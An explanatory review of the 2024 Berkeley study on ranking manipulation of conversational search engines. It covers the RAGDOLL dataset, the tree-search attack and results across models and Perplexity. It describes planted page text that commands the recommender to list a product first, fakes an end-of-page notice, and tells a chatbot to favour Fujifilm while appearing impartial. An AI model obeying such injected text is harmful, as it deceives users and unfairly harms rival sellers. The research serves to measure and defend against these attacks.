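# Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines: the 2024 study by Pfrommer, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi

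## What the study asks and how it scores a ranking

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) studies whether the owner of a product's web page can plant text there that makes an AI search engine recommend the product first. Samuel Pfrommer, Yatong Bai, Tanmay Gautam and Somayeh Sojoudi of the University of California, Berkeley, posted it as a preprint in June 2024 and presented it that November in Miami at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. They found that planted text raised the ranking of most products they tried to promote, often by several places.

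A conversational search engine, such as Perplexity, uses a language model to read retrieved web pages and write an answer, whereas an older search engine returns a list of links. The underlying technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone asks for a good blender, the service searches for relevant pages, extracts their text, and adds it to the model's input alongside the question and the service's own instructions. The model then writes its reply from all of this input, which lets it use information newer than its training data and makes invented facts less likely.

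### Why text on a page can act as an instruction

It also puts a stranger's words into the same input as the service's instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers can ensure it never runs data as a command. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line telling the model to approve their CV may well get the interview. Labelling outside text helps somewhat, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even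 when it is labelled as coming from someone else.

A prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user knowingly tries to get the model to break its safety rules, for instance to get a recipe for a drug. With an injected web page, the attacker is a third party and the user is misled.

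Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking", while *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pfrommer and colleagues add a little to the confusion by calling their method a jailbreaking technique, because they adapted it from a tree search that other researchers had built for jailbreaks, although it produces prompt injections.

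Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues had already tried to manipulate a chatbot's shopping advice in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced the idea of injecting prompts through retrieved content. One of their demonstrations, an advertisement, used Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put hidden instructions in a page stored on their own computer, telling the chatbot to favour Fujifilm when someone asked which camera to buy and to appear impartial while doing so. They published screenshots of Bing Chat following these instructions. They gave no success rate because, they said, measuring one in a live chat would require establishing how often a user's question triggers the injection and whether the effect lasts through follow-up questions. Pfrommer and colleagues describe this as anecdotal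 evidence. To go beyond it, they needed a score that a successful attack would raise.

### From an answer to a number

The formal problem starts after the search step. The service has already found n documents, d₁ to dₙ, for a query Q, such as a request for laptop recommendations. Each document is about one of n products, p₁ to pₙ. The recommender model, the language model under attack, receives the query, the documents and the product names, and writes a response.

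The same query can produce different responses for two reasons. The documents can reach the model in any order, and a product may do better when its page comes early. The model also samples each token at random from the likely candidates. Pfrommer and colleagues treat both the document order and the sampling as random variables. Their main experiments use eight products at a time, which allows 40,320 document orders even before sampling. That is too many cases to test in full, so they shuffle the documents, repeat the query, and average over the responses.

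To score a single answer, the researchers look only at the order in which it mentions the products. If a product is the j-th one mentioned,

score = n − j + 1

and a product that the answer leaves out gets 0. With eight products, the first earns 8 points and the last earns 1. Over many answers a product's scores form a distribution, which the authors call its ranking distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the product's expected score.

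The paper's small illustration has two products, a MacBook Pro and a Dell XPS. The first laptop in an answer then scores 2 and the second scores 1. Suppose that someone collects ten answers, adds a planted text to the Dell page, and collects ten more. The counts here are invented to show the arithmetic:

| What the answer mentions | MacBook score | Dell score | Answers before | Answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
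| MacBook first, Dell second | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Dell first, MacBook second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Dell only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Before the change, the MacBook averages (7 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 1.6 and the Dell averages (7 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 1.3. Afterwards, the Dell averages 1.9 and the MacBook 1.1. The maximum score is 2, so the Dell could have gained at most 0.7 points. It gained 0.6, or about 86% of the possible gain, from the planted text. Pfrommer and colleagues report their results both as points gained and as a percentage of the possible gain. The percentage makes it easier to compare a product that started near the bottom with one that started in the middle.

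The attacker's aim follows directly. The attacker owns one page, d*, about the product to promote, and may add to it any text a from a permitted set A. The set can carry limits, such as a maximum length. Everyone else's pages stay as they are. The attacker wants the text that gives the promoted product the highest expected score:

maximise E[S*] over all a in A, with d* replaced by a ⊕ d*

Here S* is the promoted product's score, E is the average over both kinds of randomness, and ⊕ means joining the two texts together. Because of the averaging, a text that works only when the attacker's page comes first in the input raises the average score only slightly. If every answer mentions every product, the points in each answer add up to the same total, 36 for eight products, so the other seven manufacturers together lose whatever one gains.

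Pfrommer and colleagues rely on the assumption that a query that retrieves the original page will generally retrieve the altered version too. If the added text made the retriever skip the page, the recommender model would never read it and the product would be worse off than before. The evidence on this assumption belongs with the tests on live services.

### What a linear score can and cannot register

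A simpler measure would be the share of answers that put the product first. With two products and no omissions, this share gives the same information as the average score, which is 1 plus the share. But with eight products, a blender that moves from eighth place to second in every answer goes from 1 point to 7, while its share of first places stays at zero. The linear score is far more useful for finding a better text, because a search based only on first places couldn't detect progress until it had nearly succeeded.

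A product that comes first in half the answers and last in the other half averages 4.5 points, the same as one that comes fourth half the time and fifth the other half. The average alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes, which are very different for a seller if most buyers take the top suggestion. The score is also linear, so moving from eighth to seventh adds as much as moving from second to first. The researchers tell the recommender model that the user will probably choose the first product listed, which is an argument for counting first places. They partly make up for this by plotting the whole ranking distribution for selected products, which shows whether a product with a middling average sometimes comes first.

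### How the problem differs from eliciting harmful content

Most earlier attacks on language models were meant to make them produce harmful output. Pfrommer and colleagues gave four reasons for treating ranking manipulation as a separate problem, some more convincing than others.

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the success of ranking manipulation is measurable. A product's place in a list can be counted, whereas whether a jailbreak has worked is partly a matter of opinion, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still write something useless or irrelevant. Researchers often have another model make that judgment. Counting places requires a list, so the researchers told the recommender model to give every product its own paragraph and put the best first. A commercial service could instead name one product and warn the reader against it, and that product would still get full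 marks.

The commercial incentive looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Pfrommer and colleagues cited search engine optimisation, the business of getting web pages higher in search results, which they valued at more than 80 billion dollars. Since then, direct evidence has emerged of companies trying the same on AI. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 31 companies, all real businesses, trying to bias AI assistants in their own favour. They used "Summarize with AI" buttons rather than planted product pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to remember the company as a trusted source. Google (2026), in *AI threats in the wild*, found something closer to the Berkeley attack. It searched a public archive of web pages and found sites with injections meant to make assistants promote their business over others, including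 one that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

It is less clear how well any of this works. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and Google judged the injections it found to be mostly unsophisticated. Google's *Spam policies for Google web search* count attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search as spam, and a page that breaks the policies risks its place in the ordinary results as well. A well-known manufacturer with a lot of ordinary search traffic therefore has more to lose than an obscure one. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that the policies cover these answers, and introduced no new rules.

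A user who gets abuse in reply to an innocent question knows that something has gone wrong, but a user who asks for a blender and is recommended one does not. This seems to me the most solid of the four points.

Users can't tell from a single answer what distribution it came from. Microsoft likewise observed that users in its own cases may not realise that anything has happened and would not know how to check. But the manipulation is not completely hidden, since anyone can read the planted text in the page's source code, and in a few of the Berkeley group's informal trials on Perplexity the answer repeated the planted sales sentence word for word.

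Finally, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that filters for harmful content are not suited to catching ranking manipulation, because they look for things like violence or drug synthesis, and a paragraph praising a beard trimmer contains neither. This is true of the filters that existed then, but one could be built for the purpose. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking manipulation, includes a test in which a language model reads a product description and decides whether its content is there to sway an AI ranking system or to describe the item to a person. The line between the two is hard to draw, because the model's instructions list exaggerated promotional claims that do not inform a buyer as a sign of manipulation, and much ordinary advertising makes such claims.

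Cruder filters do worse. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. Google had the opposite problem when it scanned the web archive, because most of the pages that a simple search flagged were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Its analysts had to run the candidates through a language model and then read what was left themselves before they trusted the results.

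## Collecting the product pages and measuring rankings before any attack

Before planting any text, the Berkeley researchers needed to collect real product pages and record how language models ranked them unaltered. Other researchers tested such manipulation on small, made-up datasets. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for making web pages more prominent in AI answers, mentions one study of ten fictitious coffee machines and another of fifty pages about invented cameras, books and news. Models have no training data about invented brands, so tests like these can't show how much a brand's reputation affects its ranking.

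Pfrommer and colleagues called their dataset RAGDOLL, for "Retrieval-Augmented Generation Deceived Ordering via AdversariaL materiaLs". It covers five groups of products: personal care, electronics, appliances, home improvement, and garden and outdoors. Each group contains ten categories, such as beard trimmers, laptops or hammocks, and each category has at least eight brands (at least nine, according to the paper's appendix), with one to three products per brand. The full dataset has 1,147 web pages. The experiments use a subset of 400 pages, with exactly eight brands per category and one page per brand, so that scores have the same range in every category.

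### From a list of products to saved pages

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, generated the first list, with a target of 20 brands per category and three products from each brand. The researchers chose it over GPT-3.5 Turbo because its more recent training data made it more likely to name current products. Its links were unreliable because shops change their web addresses faster than developers retrain models, so the researchers looked up each product through Google's search interface and collected the pages it returned.

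Many search results are not a manufacturer's page about a single product. The researchers used keyword rules to remove the obvious cases quickly and cheaply. The address had to include the brand's name and exclude the names of known retailers such as Amazon, and the page had to contain a phrase like "add to cart". They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to find what the keywords had missed, mainly small resellers and catalogue pages listing many products. They asked it to give reasons because they found that it made up fewer answers that way. Finally, they inspected the remaining addresses themselves.

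Even so, a doubtful page seems to have got through. The text for a Kemei beard trimmer includes a discounted price in Bangladeshi taka and lists the brand as a field in a table, so it looks more like a local shop's listing than a manufacturer's own page.

The researchers downloaded copies of the product pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so that others could repeat the experiments even if the sites later changed. In the notes that accompany the data (*The RAGDOLL E-Commerce Webpage Dataset*), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues advise saving each page after its scripts have run, because the raw HTML often lacks the price and availability.

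The recommender model received only a small part of each page. The researchers instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to remove menus, footers and other clutter and leave the remaining wording unchanged, then cut the result to 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. For a Pantene shampoo, the ingredient list took up much of that space, and the text ended partway through a sentence about frizzy hair in summer. If page content seems to have little effect on a model's rankings, the reason may be that the model received little useful content.

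### Ranking eight products with nothing planted

Each test started with the same request, in which a user looking to buy a product, such as a tablet, asked for recommendations. The recommender model received all eight pages for the category in random order, each labeled with its brand and product name. It was told to list every product from best to worst, judging by relevance and quality, with one paragraph for each. A program split the answer into paragraphs and matched each one to the product name it most resembled, allowing for small differences in spelling. Ten runs per category gave each product an average ranking score.

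A real service can leave products out of its answer. Puerto and colleagues had their models choose the best five of ten. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models just two sources at a time, and about 86% of the answers linked to only one of them. Under the Berkeley instructions, every product gets a place in the list, even one that a commercial service would never mention. The baseline therefore measures the order of products once all of them are in the answer, and gives little information about which ones a real service would include.

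Two details of the prompt may also have affected the results. After the eight pages, the prompt repeats the product names in the same order, which makes them more prominent than they would be on a website and gives the model a list to copy. The instructions also contain three sample answers, one of which ranks the Vitamix 5200 first among blenders. Blenders are one of the fifty categories, so this sample could favour a Vitamix product if one is among the eight.

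### Separating the name from the page

A high average doesn't show why a product did well. Samsung's tablet might come near the top because its page is persuasive, or because the model learned in training that people like Samsung. To tell these apart, Pfrommer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe each of the seven rival products, changing only the brand and model names.

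Eight names and eight pages make 64 combinations per category. The researchers drew 80 random pairings, each using every name and every page once, and gave the eight resulting products to the recommender model in random order to rank. This produced 640 scores per category, about ten for each combination.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the recommender and the original pages, the Huawei and Samsung tablets usually ranked high, while the one from CHUWI, a much less famous brand, ranked lowest. After the swap, the CHUWI page ranked poorly under almost every name, and Samsung's name did well with any page except CHUWI's. The page was therefore at least part of the reason the CHUWI tablet ranked low. The averages don't show what was wrong with the page. The tablet's specifications may have been weak, or the 1,000 characters may have contained little about it.

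To compare the influences across all fifty categories, the researchers used the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them:

F = [Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ (x − m_g)² / (N − k)]

Here x is a single score, m_g is the average of the group it belongs to, n_g is the size of that group, m is the overall average, k is the number of groups and N is the number of scores. A value near 1 means the groups differ no more than they would by chance.

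Take an invented example with two of the eight products, A and B, over three answers. A scores 8, 7 and 6, and B scores 3, 1 and 2. A's page came before B's in the first two answers and after it in the third. The same six scores can be grouped by product or by which page came earlier:

| Grouping | Scores in each group | Group averages | Between groups | Within groups | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
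| By product | A: 8, 7, 6; B: 3, 1, 2 | 7 and 2 | 37.5 | 1 | 37.5 |
| By position | Earlier: 8, 7, 2; later: 3, 1, 6 | 5.67 and 3.33 | 8.17 | 8.33 | 0.98 |

In this example the product explains the scores very well. The earlier pages have a higher average, but the scores vary so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Pfrommer and colleagues calculated three such values for each category, grouping the 640 scores by product name, by source page and by context position.

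### What drove each model's ranking

The product's name had the most effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings and the page's content had little, so the CHUWI page was an exception. Page content also had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's rankings. It had more effect on the rankings of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for which names mattered more in some product categories and pages in others.

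Context position dominated the rankings of Mixtral 8x22, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its median F-statistic for position was about 127, and in a quarter of the categories it was about 252 or higher. An F-statistic grows with the number of scores, so these values are hard to interpret on their own. With 640 scores in eight groups, a factor explains 7F / (7F + 632) of the variance. An F of 127 means that position explained about 58% of the variance in Mixtral's scores, while an F of 10 would mean about 10%.

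All the models tended to rank earlier pages higher. Later studies found the same with other models and data. When Puerto and colleagues moved a shop product's description to the front of the context, GPT-4o-mini cited it 2.77 places earlier on average. The most effective change to the text, a model-written summary placed before the original description, moved it up only 0.36 places. In all six models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested, position was one of the strongest influences on which of two sources the model cited first.

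Telling a model to ignore the order doesn't solve the problem. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this instruction on AI shopping agents and still found position effects large enough to matter commercially. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) proposes building the ranking through repeated selection instead of all at once, which reduced the bias by up to 25%.

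A strong position effect also makes the baseline less reliable. If position alone decided the ranking, every product's true average would be 4.5, but an average over ten random orders would typically be off by about 0.7 points, and the lowest of eight such averages would be roughly a point too low. The researchers then try to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category, so some of its later rise could be a return to its true average.

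### How cleanly the test separates the three influences

The main strength of the design is that the researchers shuffled names, pages and positions independently, so a famous brand couldn't benefit from always having a better page or an earlier position. But they calculated each F-statistic separately, so when they grouped scores by page, any variation due to position counted as noise. For Mixtral, removing the 58% of variation in scores that position explains would more than double the F-statistic for page content. This method of calculation therefore makes page content appear to affect Mixtral's rankings less than it does.

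Separate F-statistics also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as Samsung's name, which might do well with every page but one. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a strong effect of this kind in tests of three newer models on skincare products. When a known brand competed with nine invented ones and all the specifications were identical, the known brand won all 670 trials. Its advantage shrank sharply when the products differed. In a larger test, ratings, prices and review counts explained 82.4% of the variance in rankings, position explained 6.5% and brand explained 1.2%.

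These figures are consistent with the finding that GPT-4 Turbo relied on names. Chu and Hou chose how far apart the specifications were, and wider gaps reduce the share of the results that brand can account for. In their results, the brand mattered most when the specifications were middling. RAGDOLL's pages are short sales copy from competing manufacturers, often without ratings or other figures that a model could compare directly, so one would expect a familiar name to decide the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for names may therefore depend as much on the pages it was given as on the model.

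The rewriting adds its own errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had instructions to replace product names, but a page can identify its brand in other ways. Pantene's page mentions a "Pro-V" formula, and a Smeg blender's page mentions a "FlowBlend" system. If such terms remain, the analysis treats part of the old brand's reputation as page content. The model could also have dropped or altered facts. Random mistakes would make pages seem less influential than they are, while a page rewritten badly every time would look weak under every name, much as CHUWI's did. Vishwakarma and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce their variants. To guard against such errors, all three authors reviewed 300 of the 1,440 test cases, and they found no leaked brand names or unintended differences.

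Even a perfect rewrite can produce an implausible product. A model trained on text about Samsung's tablet may rank the product lower because the specifications under Samsung's name are wrong. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) uses a more careful swap. It presents the same page under better-known, lesser-known and invented brands, changing the names of the brand's technologies, its product codes and its web address along with the brand name. Since a real brand with an invented product might look odd, the study adds versions with a real product of that brand where one exists. RAGDOLL has no invented brand as a baseline, so its swap can show that one real name outranks another, but not how much either gains from being known.

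## Searching for text that promotes a product, and how the models differed

After measuring the baseline, Pfrommer and colleagues took the product with the lowest average score in each category and looked for a text that would move it to the top of the ranking. They did this separately for four recommender models. The 200 searches were too many to do by hand, so they had an attacker model write the texts and used the recommender's rankings to decide which ones to develop further.

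Pfrommer and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks* as a way to find jailbreaks. TAP only requires sending text to the target model and reading the replies, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. It also produces ordinary sentences, whereas methods that search token by token often produce gibberish.

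### How the search works

The attacker model first writes three starting texts. The search then runs for up to five rounds, each with three steps:

1. Branching: the attacker model writes three revisions of every text still in the running. It sees the earlier versions, shortened copies of the recommender's answers and the average score. Before each revision it has to explain in a few sentences what the answers show and what it will change.
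2. Scoring: each revision goes on the promoted product's page, and the recommender model ranks the eight products twice, with the pages in random order. The revision's score is the average of the two ranking scores.
3. Pruning: the five revisions with the highest averages go on to the next round, and the search drops the rest.

Suppose the nine revisions in the first round have average scores of 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 points. The search keeps the five that scored 3.5 or higher and produces three revisions of each, so the second round has fifteen texts to score. Because the search keeps five texts, one with a middling score can still lead to a good one later.

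The search stops early if a text averages more than 7 points out of 8 across two answers. Scores are whole numbers, so the two must be 8 and 8, or 8 and 7, which means the product comes first at least once and no lower than second the other time. *GEO-Bench*, which uses the same settings, reports that a search that never stops early tries at most 72 texts and needs 144 rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues put their main model fees at about $515, so even if the 200 searches accounted for all of that, they cost less than three dollars each on average.

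Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much branching and pruning contribute to the original jailbreak search. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of harmful requests, but on only 48% when the attacker model wrote a single revision per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search sent nearly twice as many queries to the target. Nobody has published the same test for product rankings.

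### Replacing the judge with a score

The original TAP uses a second model as an evaluator, which discards attempts that look unpromising before they reach the target and then rates how fully the target complied with the rest. Pfrommer and colleagues removed the evaluator because a program can find a product's position in a list.

This gives the attacker model more reliable feedback, since a judge model can be wrong about whether a jailbreak worked. It also removes the early screening, so the recommender has to rank the products twice for every text, even texts that have no chance of working.

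Each text's score also rests on only two rankings. If the promoted page happens to come early in the input both times, a mediocre text gets a high score, so a search that picks the best of several dozen texts will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. Pfrommer and colleagues chose two rankings and a shallow tree to save money. They point out that a large company promoting a few products could afford a much more thorough search, so a determined attacker might do better than they did.

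### What the successful texts were like

The published examples, all written against GPT-4 Turbo, promote a Kemei beard trimmer, a Pantene shampoo and a Smeg hand blender. Each contains a command to the recommender to put the product first, surrounded by praise. The trimmer and blender texts present this command as a way to satisfy users. The blender text also specifies the answer's opening sentence, which makes it hard for the model to name another product first.

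The shampoo text starts with a false notice that the page has ended, so that the words after it seem to come from somewhere else. This fits what Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found about how models judge who is speaking. The text then describes any page that contradicts it as outdated.

Most of these techniques came from the attacker model's instructions. The instructions suggested using commands and dictating how the answer should begin, and they allowed the model to lie. They included two sample texts that also appealed to user satisfaction and disparaged rival products. The search therefore shows that these techniques work, but it may have missed better ones. It also can't show which technique matters most, because each text combines several and the researchers didn't remove them one at a time.

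The instructions describe the text as something to add at the end of the page, but the researchers put it at the beginning, which may have weakened the attack. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that injections at the end of a search passage usually damaged a ranking more than the same words at the start.

### Results for the four models

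The planted text raised the average score of the promoted products on all four models:

| Recommender model | Mean points gained | Mean share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |

The last column is the percentage from the MacBook and Dell example, now with a maximum score of 8:

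share of possible gain = (score after − score before) / (8 − score before)

An invented hair dryer that goes from 2 points to 7 gains 5 of the 6 points available, or 83%. One that goes from 5 to 7 gains only 2 points, but that is 67% of the 3 available.

Using percentages changes the comparison most for Mixtral. Its mean gain was only 0.75 points larger than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but its share of the possible gain was almost 19 percentage points higher. Dividing each mean gain by its share gives a rough estimate of the products' starting scores, about 2.6 points for Mixtral and about 2 for the other three models. By the same estimate, the promoted products finished at about 7.7 points with Llama, 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 6.7 with Mixtral and 5.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A typical promoted product on GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore ended up between third and fourth place.

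Page order made Mixtral's baseline unreliable, so up to about one point of its gain may be a return to the products' true averages. That would still leave a gain of about three points.

The effect also varied between products, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 Turbo had usually placed the CHUWI tablet in the bottom half, but consistently ranked it first once its page contained the planted text. Some other products were much harder to promote.

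### Why some models were easier to manipulate

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that Llama was the most vulnerable because page content influenced it more. The baseline tests support this explanation for Llama, but GPT-4 Turbo doesn't fit it. Ordinary page content had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, yet planted text achieved 83% of the possible gain. Ordinary pages had about as little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but planted text achieved only 58% of the possible gain there.

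The baseline measure may be the wrong one for this purpose, because it records how much a product's score changes when one manufacturer's sales copy replaces another's. A model could read all eight pages closely and find little difference between them. A command to list a product first is a different kind of content, so a model that ignores the difference between two shampoo descriptions may still obey it.

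The researchers' alternative explanation is instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. This training may make a model respond to anything that looks like a request, wherever it appears in the input. That would explain why GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, if GPT-4 Turbo was also better at following instructions. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how well each model follows instructions or compare commands to equally enthusiastic text that had no commands.

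The experiment also wasn't a controlled comparison of models. Each model was tested on its own lowest-ranked products, so Llama's fifty targets were not necessarily the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. The search also developed separate texts against each model, and some searches may have gone better than others. The four models come from three developers and differ in size, age and training data. With so few models, almost any trait that is strongest in Llama and weakest in GPT-3.5 Turbo would look like the cause of the difference in their results.

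Pfrommer and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, that greater capability doesn't automatically protect a model, and the GPT-4 Turbo results are enough to support it. They go further when they suggest that future models, which will read documents more carefully, might be even easier to manipulate.

### Re-testing the tree search

GEO-Bench compares the tree search with other methods under the same conditions. It has 15 methods in all: three that use the ranking model's internals to optimise a string of tokens, the tree search, a single unguided attempt by the attacker model, and ten styles of rewriting. The test covers 729 products and other items in 83 lists, including 399 RAGDOLL products with shortened descriptions. Every method faces the same ranking prompt and the same ten random orders, and the target's result is its median place. The main measure is

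gain = (place before − place after) / (number of items − 1)

so moving from last to first counts as 1.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the ranker, the tree search had the highest mean gain, 0.179. The single attempt by the same attacker model gained 0.053, so trying texts on the ranker and revising them made a large difference. The best rewriting style, which combines several kinds of improvement without testing text on the ranker, gained 0.125. The tree search's lead over this style was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, and with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker the two were about equal.

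The gains also depended heavily on the products. The tree search achieved a gain of 0.32 on the RAGDOLL products but only 0.05 on a set of invented coffee machines, cameras and books, where no other method did much better.

These figures look much smaller than the original ones, partly because they measure something different. A product that rises from fourth place to first in a list of eight has gained as much as it can, but it scores only 3/7, or 0.43, on this measure. GEO-Bench also uses every item as a target, including those already at or near the top. The average target therefore starts in the middle of its list, so even a perfect attack would have a mean gain of only about 0.5, and 0.32 is nearly two thirds of that.

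The GEO-Bench result still isn't comparable with Llama's 96%. The GEO-Bench attacker model was instructed to write natural product copy, with no instructions to the AI and no words such as "first" or "recommend". It was also much smaller than the models in the Berkeley tests, though it had the advantage of information on which products it was competing with. The result does add something to the argument about instruction-following, because it shows that text can move a product up without containing instructions.

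On GEO-Bench, the texts were also tested to see whether they had succeeded by luck. The search brought 61% of its targets to first place in both trial orders. Over ten new orders, 78% of these still had a median place of 1, meaning they came first in at least six of the ten. They make up a little under half of all targets. Two trial rankings are thus a fairly good guide to whether a text will keep working, though about one in five apparent successes didn't last.

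*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared the tree search with its own method, which uses the ranking model's internals to find text that promotes a product, reads reasonably well and avoids obvious promotional words. On RAGDOLL products, this method beat the tree search with three of the four models tested, all of which had seven or eight billion parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average final place was 1.98, against 2.84 for the tree search. The tree search did better with Vicuna, at 2.21 against 2.39.

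The comparison may have been unfair to the tree search. Tang and colleagues kept its original settings and long prompts, which small models handled badly, and they had to repeat runs until the output had the right format.

StealthRank's results also depended on the test conditions. GEO-Bench, which shares two authors with StealthRank, scored the same StealthRank texts again under its common procedure, and their mean gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The original script used a prompt format meant for an older Llama model, and it differed in how it listed the products and worded the request. GEO-Bench didn't test these changes separately, so it is unclear which one mattered.

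The new conditions in turn favoured the tree search, which tested its texts under the same prompt that GEO-Bench later used to score them, while StealthRank's texts had been built for a different prompt. The original Berkeley results, except for the test on Perplexity's model, have the same advantage. Pfrommer and colleagues developed and measured those texts with one recommender prompt.

### Model family, size and training

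Tests on more models give some support to the idea that capable models are easier to manipulate. Yin and colleagues gave models sets of passages from web searches and planted one of two fixed, hand-written injections in a passage the model had not chosen. One injection replaces the ranking task with an order to pick the passage, and the other changes the definition of relevance. The wording is the same for every model, which avoids one weakness of the Berkeley comparison.

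Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but the pattern varied by model family. When Google's Gemma 3 models chose between two passages, the direct order succeeded 16% of the time with the smallest model, then 61%, 96% and 99% as size increased. Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models varied erratically with size. The injection that redefines relevance worked in 75% of trials with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 3% with the 1.7-billion, 8% with the 8-billion and 98% with the 14-billion.

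Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, largely resisted both injections, which succeeded about 3% of the time on average. It has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues think this design explains the resistance, but they tested no other encoder-decoder family. Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the newer models, so the design may not be the reason.

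They also measured the damage to a full ranking of 100 passages, and it was again greater for more capable models. In this test they altered every irrelevant passage, which they admit an attacker could rarely do. Their first test is closer to the situation of a seller who controls one product page.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) likewise found that size does not protect commercial models. In its tests of twelve models, polluted web pages misled Gemini 3.1 Pro about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

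Anthropic's Claude models show the opposite trend. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, planted an instruction in one of them, and counted how often the promoted product came first or second. The rate rose from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini, and it also rose with three GPT-5 models. It fell from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 54% to 8% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, showed no significant change.

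Opus put the product in its top two less often when the product's page contained the instruction than when the product had no page at all. When Paeng replaced the altered document with one about another brand, Opus still put the product in its top two 28% of the time. Paeng attributes this to safety training that makes the model treat an injection as a violation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of model size, and it covers only one type of product.

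Emotional stories, claims to be up to date and invented rankings still raised the product's rate with Sonnet from 26% to 70%, without any instruction to the AI. A tree search against Sonnet would probably give the commands low scores in its first round, drop them and develop the persuasive text instead.

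## Whether the attack works on live services and in full search pipelines

In their main tests, Pfrommer and colleagues pasted a short extract of each page into the recommender model's input. A live service has to find the page, download it and pull the text out of its code, and it may then split or summarise that text. Planted text could get lost at any of these steps.

### Perplexity

The researchers couldn't run automated tests on Perplexity's full search tool because the company offered no programming interface for it. Instead, they used Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages. They put copies of the RAGDOLL pages on their own server, with random strings as file names so that the addresses didn't reveal the brand. In the prompt, they replaced the page text with these addresses and instructed the model to read and compare the pages.

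For Sonar, the researchers reused the texts that the tree search had found for GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated the text 15 times across each promoted page so that some of it would probably reach the model however the service divided the page.

The promoted products gained 2.89 points on average, or 54% of the possible gain. The same texts had raised them by 5.00 points, or 83%, on GPT-4 Turbo itself. Dividing the mean gain by its share of the possible gain, as for the other models, suggests that the products rose from about 2.7 points to about 5.6, between third and fourth place. The Smeg hand blender, which Pfrommer and colleagues describe as a relatively successful case, rose from 1.6 to 5.5.

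The researchers picked the products for their low scores on GPT-4 Turbo, not on Sonar, so regression to the mean should explain less of the rise here than in the other results.

The reason for the smaller gain is unclear. Sonar may have been less susceptible to the texts, the page processing may have removed some of them, or the wording may have suited GPT-4 Turbo specifically. Running the tree search directly against Sonar would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers also wrote the system prompt themselves, so Sonar followed their instructions for listing products rather than those Perplexity gives its own search tool.

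The researchers tested Perplexity's public website separately, in May 2024. It seemed to use no more than three URLs from a user's question, so they supplied the Smeg page and two rival pages, from Tefal and Breville, and rotated the order. With the original Smeg page, Perplexity tended not to choose any of the three and drew on other sites. With the altered page, it consistently recommended the Smeg. Some answers repeated the planted sales sentence, which makes coincidence unlikely, but the researchers call the demonstration "both anecdotal and ephemeral" and give no success rate.

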